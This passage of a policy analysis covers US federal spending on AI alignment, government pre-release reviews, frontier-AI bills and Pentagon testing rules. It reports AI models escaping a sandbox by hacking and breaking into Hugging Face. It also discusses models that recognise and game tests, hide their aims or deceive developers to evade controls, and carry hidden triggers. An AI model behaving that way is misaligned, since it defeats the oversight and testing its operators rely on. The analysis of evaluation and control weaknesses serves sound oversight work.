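Hastings-Woodhouse tries to prevent this by giving the board its powers through an act of Congress, but the institutions she borrows from are less independent than they look. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, and that June he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The law also lets the defense secretary block some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though the secretary must give Congress the reasons. A president who thought China was weeks from AGI could replace the board members who wanted to wait, or order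 the staff to resume training without the board's approval. The training run could finish before a court ruled on any lawsuit.

Congress could at least make waivers harder to use by requiring the president to sign each one personally, explain it to cleared legislators within a day and renew it every 30 days. The Navy requires independent approval for SUBSAFE waivers, but a president has no superior who could impose that requirement. Forethought's kill switches would be harder to override than a statute because foreign leaders would have access to them, but Congress seems very unlikely to let a country such as Germany switch off an American data center.

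### A fixed minimum or a flexible commitment

A guaranteed minimum share of computing power for alignment would be simpler to enforce than a general duty to be careful, because auditors could compare the project's computing logs with the legal minimum without judging whether a model was safe. It would also stop a director from quickly moving most of the automated researchers off alignment.

The main argument against a fixed quota is that the right share changes over time. Early in a project, researchers might have few alignment experiments that need many chips, so a 20% quota could waste computing power or tempt managers to relabel other work as alignment research. In the last months before the project builds a dangerous system, 20% could be far too low, and managers might treat meeting the quota as all they had to do. If leaders kept it, a promise to do as much alignment research as the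 evidence requires would be better in both periods.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar question about treaties. It objects that the *AI 2040* scenario has detailed arrangements for monitoring chips but no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In a 2031 episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and yell at each other until they agree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose. He thought that handling such cases one at a time, with all research in the open, would still be a significant improvement on the present.

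He may be right about treaties, since two rival governments might never agree on stricter rules. A national project is different because one legislature can write the rules before the pressure starts. Companies' records are another reason not to rely on flexibility. OpenAI reportedly fell far short of its 20% pledge. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. The leaders of a state project would face the same temptation whenever China seemed to be catching up.

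Congress could combine a low minimum with the freedom to spend more. For example, it could require 10% of compute for alignment every month, rising to 50% while the board was delaying a model because it lacked a safety case. With three months of delays, alignment would get at least 20% of the year's compute, and the chips freed by a pause would not sit idle. These percentages are guesses. The higher rate would also give managers a reason to hide weaknesses in a safety case, so the board would need its own access to the test results. If the president could suspend the minimum in an emergency, alignment researchers might lose their chips when a close rival made their work most urgent.

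## US federal funding for alignment research since 2023

Congress has never required a minimum share of AI spending to go to alignment, so federal support for it depends on yearly budgets and officials' choices. A president can order agencies to study AI safety, but only Congress can appropriate money, and agencies may take years to spend it. Since 2023, two administrations have announced a good deal of work on making AI trustworthy, usually with little new money and sometimes with none.

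### What the Biden administration ordered and paid for

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. It also directed NIST, the standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. An executive order can't appropriate money, and this one didn't set up an alignment research program. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but didn't cut any alignment funding.

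The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST within days of Biden's order. In 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, as head of AI safety. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, which would have paid for 40 employees at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing power. Biden asked for nearly $50 million for the institute and related work in fiscal 2025, but Congress mostly extended the previous year's budget instead. The institute also spent much of its time testing companies' models for abilities useful in cyberattacks or biological weapons, so only part of its budget went to alignment research.

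In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department, intelligence agencies and others to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. Examples included interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and formal methods (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended). The agencies had to fund this research from their existing budgets, and they had less than three months before the administration changed. Trump then ordered a review of everything officials had done under Executive Order 14110, including the memorandum. Nobody seems to have published how much agencies spent because of the memorandum, but it was probably very little.

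### Grants for safe learning systems and military research

In early 2023, before Biden signed his order, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, announced a $20 million program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The charity Open Philanthropy promised $5 million of this, so the federal share was about $15 million. The NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round that autumn and took applications for a second round until January 2024.

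The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program put real money into research, but "learning-enabled systems" covers anything that learns from data, including robots and driverless cars. A proof that a drone won't leave its flight path is useful safety work, though it has little bearing on a language model with hidden aims. The program was also small compared with the NSF's other AI spending. The NSF later put $75 million into one project to build open AI models for science, five times the federal contribution to the program, and $100 million into a group of national AI institutes.

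The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, has worked on related problems for longer. Its GARD program, which began before 2023, developed defenses against people who try to fool AI systems, for example by altering an image so that a model misreads it. SABER, a newer program, is meant to give the military a team that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and can't do. AI Quantified is the closest of the three to alignment research, but it focuses more on a model's abilities than on its aims. DARPA doesn't publish a total for alignment, so any estimate of federal spending has to include a guess for these programs.

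### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. His examples did not include loss of control. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February.

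The administration also wanted to shrink NIST. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, reports that Congress instead gave it $1,847.1 million. More than a third of that was for projects picked by members of Congress. Without those projects, NIST got $1,183.9 million, slightly more than the previous year's $1,157 million.

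Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Congress set no minimum for CAISI, so NIST could have spent much less on the center without breaking its instructions. NIST seems to have spent slightly more than $10 million, since Gates and Szakal put the center's existing budget at $11 million.

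CAISI has about $11 million a year. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $28 million, which Congress has not yet approved, while proposing to cut the budget for NIST's laboratories as a whole by about 14%. Gates and Szakal say the increase would help CAISI test commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study advanced Chinese models, judge how fast AI is progressing, and promote the adoption of American AI abroad. Some of this work could overlap with alignment, because a center that tests models may well notice deceptive ones, but the description does not require research into the causes of deception.

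CAISI also has no statute establishing it, so a commerce secretary can change its name and mission, as Lutnick did. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on CAISI that could make the center more permanent. A stable mandate would help with hiring, but Congress would still have to fund the center each year.

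### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the clearest sign that federal support for alignment research can survive a change of administration. The plan is mostly about removing regulations, building data centers and exporting American technology, but one section tells agencies to invest in interpretability, control and robustness. It says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. It recommends a DARPA program on these subjects with CAISI and the NSF, and calls for prioritizing them in the next national plan for AI research. Like Biden's order, the plan couldn't appropriate money.

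The resulting program is AI Forge. In January 2026 its organizers brought together eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The list appeared in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want to apply. It has five problems in each of three areas:

- Interpretability includes tracing why an AI agent took a long series of actions and finding the cause of a failure that appears only after many steps.
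- Control includes building models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help, containing untrustworthy agents and correcting an agent while it is working.
- Adversarial robustness means keeping AI systems reliable when somebody attacks them, for example by planting harmful examples in their training data.

The section on control describes alignment more precisely than most government documents. It explains that training may reward the wrong thing, or that a model may learn a goal that works in training but fails in a new situation. It also warns that capable agents can recognize a test and "game" it, and calls for researchers to probe for "deception and goal drift." The third area is mainly security research, so at most about two-thirds of the program is alignment research.

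DARPA argues that companies leave these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings no immediate profit. This resembles the argument that companies will neglect faults customers can't see. But DARPA also accepts some risks for the sake of military benefits. In its guide, it says the operational benefits of models that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such models secure.

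DARPA's guide gives no total budget for AI Forge, so it is unclear how much money the program will get. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a project can receive between $750,000 and $3 million, or more, for up to a year. A counter on the program's website, which GovSignals hosts, showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

A second list of problems is even more relevant to automated research labor. It covers how people can keep control over AI systems that do research and run experiments autonomously, and it adds a fourth area, on when to keep trusting a system as conditions change. The organizers planned to publish the next schedule on October 23, 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan. AI companies had released several generations of models in that time.

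### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a state AI megaproject. Trump launched it in November 2025 to use AI to double the output of American science within a decade. The Energy Department leads it, and more than 15 agencies take part. The project mostly applies AI to science, using models supplied by companies or built by its own teams for particular fields. It isn't trying to build AGI, so its spending is only indirect evidence of what a government trying to build AGI would do.

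In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the money as "Federal commitments." The total includes research awards and the data and research facilities that agencies are contributing, but the announcement doesn't give separate amounts for each. The American Institute of Physics reports that the Energy Department was providing over $250 million for research awards. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and, after that, over $1.3 billion in money that Congress had not yet appropriated. Companies and other partners promised a separate $800 million or more, some of it in kind, such as $40 million in computing credits and AI use from Google.

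The White House listed 18 scientific and technical challenges for the project, including childhood cancer, the power grid, quantum computers, nuclear weapon parts and robotic laboratories. None is about keeping AI under control or finding out whether it can be trusted.

A Department of Energy (2026) diagram shows the main teams in the consortium that develops AI models for the Genesis Mission, including "Safety and Security," "Model Evaluation," and "AI Self Improvement." The diagram gives no budgets, so the size of the safety team is unclear. The consortium would be a sensible place to do alignment research if the government wanted to fund it through Genesis.

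### Counting the awards on trustworthy AI

The Department of Energy announced the first 278 Genesis Mission awards on July 22, 2026. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories lead 87, and companies and nonprofits lead the rest, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). The department's full list (2026) gives each project's title and lead researcher. The count here is based on a reading of all 278 titles and includes projects whose main subject is whether an AI system can be trusted or can withstand attack. It excludes projects that use AI to make something else safer, such as a reactor.

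None of the titles mentions alignment. Nine are about trust or robustness:

- Four are about resisting deliberate attacks on AI, in scientific work generally (two projects), in power grids and in battery management.
- Three would monitor or protect AI-driven research while it is running.
- One would trace threats in Genesis projects to their source.
- One would check AI-assisted scientific computing and manage the errors that agents make.

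A looser count reaches 11 by including a tool for tracing the sources behind a scientific model's output and a secure, isolated computing system for laboratories. In several other titles, words like "safe" or "verifiable" describe a particular product, such as a robot for handling laboratory tools. A count based on titles could also miss relevant work. A fusion project, for example, might spend a tenth of its money checking whether its AI agents report their results honestly without mentioning this in its title.

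The list doesn't say how much each project gets. Klein (2026), in *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission for National Science Challenges*, reports that the smaller, Phase I awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and that larger, Phase II awards were meant to be worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. One of the July awards is a Phase II project worth $60 million, for designing and running nuclear reactors with AI. If the other 277 are all Phase I awards, the arithmetic is:

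Work on trust: 9 × $0.5 million to 9 × $0.75 million = $4.5 million to $6.75 million

All July awards: $60 million + 277 × $0.5 million to $60 million + 277 × $0.75 million = about $199 million to $268 million

The share for trust is therefore 2.3% to 2.5%, or about 3% using the looser count. The range for the total is consistent with the roughly $250 million the department set aside. The share for alignment in the strict sense could be zero. Most of the nine projects assume that the danger comes from an outside attacker or an ordinary error, rather than from an AI system that works against its operators. The department can still cancel awards during negotiations.

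In October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new total as 297 projects, although the 278 earlier projects and 18 new ones add up to 296. The first nine Phase II projects it describes include work on fusion, RNA, particle accelerators and rare-earth metals, and none is about trust in AI. The average Phase II award in October was $13.25 million, about twice the maximum combined funding for the nine projects on trust in AI.

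That imbalance could change quickly. Phase I teams have until December 17, 2026, to apply for Phase II money, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). A single Phase II award would give one trust project at least about as much money as all nine have now. The Department of Energy (2026) told applicants that projects that don't win a Phase II award will end.

### An estimate of the federal alignment share

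No agency reports how much the government spends on alignment, so any estimate of the federal share depends on guesses. The estimate below uses fiscal 2026 figures where possible. The low column includes only work that is probably about alignment. The high column includes nearly all work on trustworthy AI, plus a first set of AI Forge projects that had not yet started.

| Program | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Reasoning |
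|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 1 | 11 | About a tenth of its budget, or all of it |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2 | 5 | $15 million of federal money over three years, in part or in full |
| Genesis awards | 0 | 8 | None, or 11 awards at $750,000 |
| AI Forge | 0 | 30 | No projects, or ten at $3 million |
| Other DARPA programs | 0 | 30 | A rough allowance |
| Total | 3 | 84 | |

Biden's last budget request put AI research at civilian agencies at roughly $3 billion a year. Dividing the totals by that gives:

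$3 million ÷ $3,000 million = 0.1%

$84 million ÷ $3,000 million = 2.8%

The true figure is probably below 1%, because the high column includes unspent money and a lot of security research. Two-thirds of the high total comes from AI Forge and the other DARPA programs, which have no published alignment budgets. The $3 billion excludes military AI research, even though the high column includes DARPA, and adding that research would lower the share further. Some alignment spending may also be missing, which would raise the share. The table wouldn't include classified work, and some university researchers probably study alignment with ordinary computer science grants.

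The Genesis Mission makes the total harder to estimate. If its $5 billion were all new money and agencies spent it over five years, it would add $1 billion a year, and the range would fall to between 0.1% and 2.1%. But some of the money may come from existing research budgets. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. If those reports are right, Genesis adds less to total spending than its announcements suggest, and some of the "AI research" in the total is older science with AI added.

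These shares are much smaller than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic used for safety, but the two are hard to compare. The federal figure is a share of money, most of which pays for scientists to use AI or for basic computer science, and it would be unreasonable to expect a cancer laboratory to spend 6% of its AI grant on alignment. The share also depends heavily on the total chosen. CAISI's $10 million limit is 18% of the $55 million that Congress directed to AI at NIST, because testing and measurement are NIST's job.

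The dollar amount is more informative than the share. Even $84 million a year would pay for only a few hundred researchers with modest computing power, and $3 million would pay for about a dozen. The federal government has therefore contributed very little to alignment so far.

### Whether talk of rivalry changed the sums

After January 2025 the government's language changed more than its spending on alignment. Biden's order was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, while the Action Plan is about winning a race. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says of super intelligence, the government's new name for AI, "America is in a race" and "We intend to win it." NIST updated its general page on AI the day after Trump's September 2026 order on the name. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title but still directs readers to the agency's guidance on managing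 AI risks, which dates from the Biden years. According to GovSignals, the AI Forge website now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The main budget for safety testing hardly changed. Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 and set the same limit for CAISI in fiscal 2026. The NSF's program closed to new applications a year before Trump returned to office, so the change of language can't explain why it ended. AI Forge may eventually become a larger replacement. Its stated purpose is military advantage, but its list of problems is closer to alignment than the NSF's broad focus on learning systems.

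This is some evidence against the view that treating AI as a security race leads the government to drop alignment. It shows that officials will support such work if they can describe it as making military AI reliable. However, the comparison is imperfect. Biden's memorandum already treated AI as a matter of national security and wanted the United States to stay ahead, so rivalry also shaped the earlier period. Congress, which sets the budgets, changed less than the White House did. Alignment also had so little federal money that a hostile administration could hardly have cut much.

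Rivalry seems to have influenced where the large new sums went. The government committed $5 billion to using AI in science, energy and weapons, while its safety programs remained hundreds of times smaller or still had no published budget. Federal alignment work may have stayed the same size while its share of the total fell, because other federal AI work grew.

The largest of those programs with a known budget, CAISI, gets about one dollar for every 450 in the Genesis commitments.

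The administration justified its 2027 request for CAISI partly by the need to study Chinese models and keep American companies dominant, which suggests that rivalry can also raise a safety agency's budget. The proposed increase of $17 million is more than the entire federal contribution to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the administration asked for it while cutting the rest of NIST's laboratories. The request doesn't set aside any of the increase for research into why models deceive people, so if Congress approves it, CAISI's managers will have to decide how much to spend on that.

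## How government control over model releases affects safety work

The US government spends very little on alignment research, but in 2026 it began to delay and withdraw AI models. This power lets it influence private research budgets many times larger than its own. A developer earns nothing from customers on a model it can't release, so it will pay for work that makes a delay less likely.

If a new model would earn $200 million a week and a government review has a 30% chance of delaying it by four weeks, the developer's expected loss is $240 million. Cutting the chance of a delay to 10% is worth $160 million. If reviewers check only whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer will spend on blocking jailbreaks and watching for suspicious users. Alignment research that doesn't affect the review is worth nothing in this calculation.

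Alignment could lose staff to misuse testing, which requires much the same skills as testing models for deception. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research labor and uses six for safety, three of them on alignment. A cyber review then requires two more units. If managers take them from alignment rather than product work, alignment's share of the labor falls from 3% to 1%, but the developer can still truthfully report that 6% goes to safety.

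A cyber review helps a little with loss of control. The OpenAI models that escaped their sandbox in July did so by hacking. A developer that knows how well a model can hack can better judge how strongly to contain it, although containment doesn't change the model's goals.

### What the June order tests

President Trump signed the order on early access to models on June 2, 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The order reflects officials' alarm at models that find security flaws very quickly, starting with Anthropic's Mythos (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities (the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count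 as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Developers of covered models may give the government access to the models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House canceled the signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

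The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, argues that Trump couldn't have imposed licensing through it anyway, because the order doesn't rely on any law that would allow it. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework may include tests for deception or loss of control, but the published order requires only the cyber test.

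Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, points out that most lab staff lack security clearance, so they can't know whether the model they are training is covered. The post also raises the question of what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They could find some faults, as two outsiders did at OpenAI in three weeks, but 30 days is rarely long enough to work out why a model deceives people and retrain it.

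Like the NSA, CAISI tests AI models. By May, it had agreements to evaluate unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). CAISI's instructions emphasize cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its reviews probably reward much the same work as the NSA's tests.

### What developers changed

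On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that officials and the company disagreed about a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

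It is unclear what Anthropic changed to get its models back. The dispute over their withdrawal was about misuse, so the fix probably involved little alignment research. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very worried about the model and were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which had already called the company a supply chain risk. If so, more safety research wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal, and other developers might reasonably conclude that they need to improve their lobbying.

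Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organizations the government had vetted. The company said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, the Center for American Progress reports. The known change was to the list of customers. OpenAI may also have altered the model during those twelve days, but any such changes aren't publicly known.

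These cases are only part of the record. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. Officials could have demanded alignment work in one of those cases without the public knowing, and they have the leverage to do so. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes advance vetting, warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions. The institute fears demands that restrict speech, but an official could use the same leverage to ask a company to devote a tenth of its compute to alignment.

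### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA has also asked companies to pause a line of research. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency asked the two companies to pause it and leave any further research to a small team working closely with the NSA. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

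The NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

The request is the clearest case so far of the US government steering research inside private AI laboratories, and it apparently required no new law or government ownership stake. There is no evidence in the reports that the idle researchers and chips were moved to alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic did restrict their models' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but that is a safeguard against misuse rather than alignment work.

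Officials who feared losing control of AI could use a similar request to pause work on AI that improves itself, but would probably meet more resistance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority over code-breaking research but called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong.

The pause also shows how quickly people start to worry about a rival. One of Reuters' sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the same mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic also said that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, according to *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026),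 a Chinese report on the Reuters story. Their argument is weaker against a pause for alignment. China can use a code-breaking method no matter how it finds one, but a developer that pauses to fix its own model benefits even if nobody else stops.

### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None appears to set a minimum share of spending for alignment, so their effect on that spending would depend on what the evaluators test and what the government punishes.

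Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version she and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have required companies to report serious incidents, including loss of control and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Companies would have had 72 hours to report, and three of the four kinds of incident would have been reportable even if they caused no harm, according to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

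A duty to report when a model deceives its developer could lead companies to fund better monitoring, because they have to detect deception before they can report it. It could also discourage companies from looking, since a company that finds no deception has nothing to report. The outcome would depend largely on how hard the verifiers searched for deception.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That would give the developer in the earlier example a strong reason to spend up to $160 million on passing. If the approval tests covered hidden aims as well as cyberattacks, much of that money could go to alignment. But a developer might train its model to pass the tests without removing its hidden aims. Release controls also do little about a model a company uses only for its own research. Keeping a model from customers could even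 free chips for developing the next one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as release. Resident evaluators could watch a model in ordinary work, where it would have fewer signs that it was being tested. They would need to be highly skilled, and CAISI's current budget of about $11 million wouldn't pay for many of them.

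The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is the most direct financial incentive for alignment in any of the bills, because misalignment roughly means that a model acts in ways its developer didn't intend. Under such a law, OpenAI might have owed Hugging Face compensation for the July break-in. Liability would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because one could cost more than the company is worth.

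CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the resources it uses to develop frontier models, and require "meaningful human oversight". In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If a tenth of the freed 46 percentage points went to alignment, alignment's share would rise by 4.6 points, which is large compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported for all safety work. But the limit on growth wouldn't by itself require more alignment work, so the company could instead use all the freed compute to serve customers.

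| Bill | Main source of pressure | Alignment work it might pay for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside verifiers, incident reports | Monitoring for deception | No binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Whatever the approval tests cover | Little effect on internal use |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Resident evaluators, liability, limits on growth | Preventing unintended actions, human oversight | Most measures start after 18 months |

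If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but those are better suited to stopping a dangerous model than to funding years of research. The White House may act sooner on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

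Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Covering evasion improves on a test of cyber abilities alone. But it would be very hard to show that a risk is imminent when the model may be hiding its aims, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

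### Whether compliance displaces research

Opponents worry that such rules will take time away from better work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that when lawmakers circulated a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, some in the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that standards which grow out of industry practice adapt to new technology, while licensing tends to become rigid and protect established companies.

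Compliance could especially hurt alignment research, because the people best able to explain a model's faults to an auditor are the ones studying them. If 60 alignment researchers each spent a fifth of their time on audits, the company would lose the work of 12 full-time researchers. AI systems could draft much of the paperwork, but people would still have to be responsible for it.

Supporters of regulation reply that voluntary work is unreliable. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited cases of AI models escaping that summer and called for mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. That is a good reason to accept some lost research time, but it doesn't show that the loss would be small.

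Alignment tests don't yet work well enough for compliance to be routine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, observes that the most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. A developer that had to pass a serious test for hidden aims in its models would have to do alignment research to help invent the test.

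Requiring government approval for model releases leads to more safety research only if regulators reject weak evidence. If they accept a long questionnaire, companies will hire people to fill it in instead of doing the research. METR could only criticize Anthropic's risk report as inadequate, but a regulator with the same doubts and the power to withhold approval could have delayed the next model until the company did the missing research.

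## Defense contracts and testing requirements

A government can also influence AI developers as a customer, by refusing to buy models that don't meet its conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon used this power to fight one developer's limits on military use. There is little public sign that the Pentagon has used it to demand evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

### From a requirement to a research budget

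A purchasing rule changes what a developer researches only if five steps all work:

- Officials write a requirement. They may ask only for speed and accuracy, or for something nobody can measure yet, such as a guarantee that a model won't deceive its operators.
- Contracting officers turn the requirement into a clause. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers were prototype deals, which US law exempts from most standard purchasing rules, so many conditions apply only if somebody negotiates them.
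- Testers check whether the model complies. They may lack time, skill or access to training records, and the model may recognize the test.
- A senior official decides whether to field the system. Commanders who want it immediately can press for a waiver.
- The supplier changes its research. It has little reason to if the research costs more than the contract is worth, or if training the model on the test is a cheaper way to pass.

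Testing is the weakest step for alignment. If a system gets through 300 realistic trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the system behaves the same in the field as in the trials. A model that behaved well because it recognized a trial could pass 300,000 of them without the testers learning how it would behave in a war.

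### The rules in force

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and apparently last revised in January 2023. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic tests against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander set, it must stop or ask for more instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, and Congress now requires notice of waivers.

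Realistic trials would give a model fewer clues that it was being tested, so the directive might catch a model that deceives clumsily. But testers can't stage a real war, and the directive doesn't require them to examine how a model works internally. It also covers only weapons and excludes cyber tools, so it doesn't apply to a language model that drafts intelligence reports, like the one that caused the scare over the Chinese ship.

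The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models, with a common assessment method due by June 2027 and assessments of major systems due by January 2028. Developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then. The act's AI Futures Steering Committee makes plans but does no testing.

The same act calls for security standards in AI contracts, covering dangers such as tampering and poisoned training data. These standards could incidentally help alignment, because a tampered model may work normally until it meets a secret trigger, and a scheming model could look much the same from outside. A supplier that had to show its model contained no such trigger would need methods for finding hidden behavior. But most suppliers would probably start with guarded servers and data checks, which would not detect aims that a model picked up in ordinary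 training. Congress usually finishes its yearly defense act in December, so the fiscal 2027 act is its next chance to ask for a test of hidden aims.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to about 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to give independent judgments on new weapons. Hegseth considered much of its work redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. The armed services still run most tests themselves, but fewer outsiders now check their plans and results. The office had issued a manual on testing AI only months before the cuts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report agreement among respondents inside the system that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI.

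The department's January 2026 AI strategy could weaken testing further. It treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to fast adoption and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so a future secretary could also change it without a vote in Congress.

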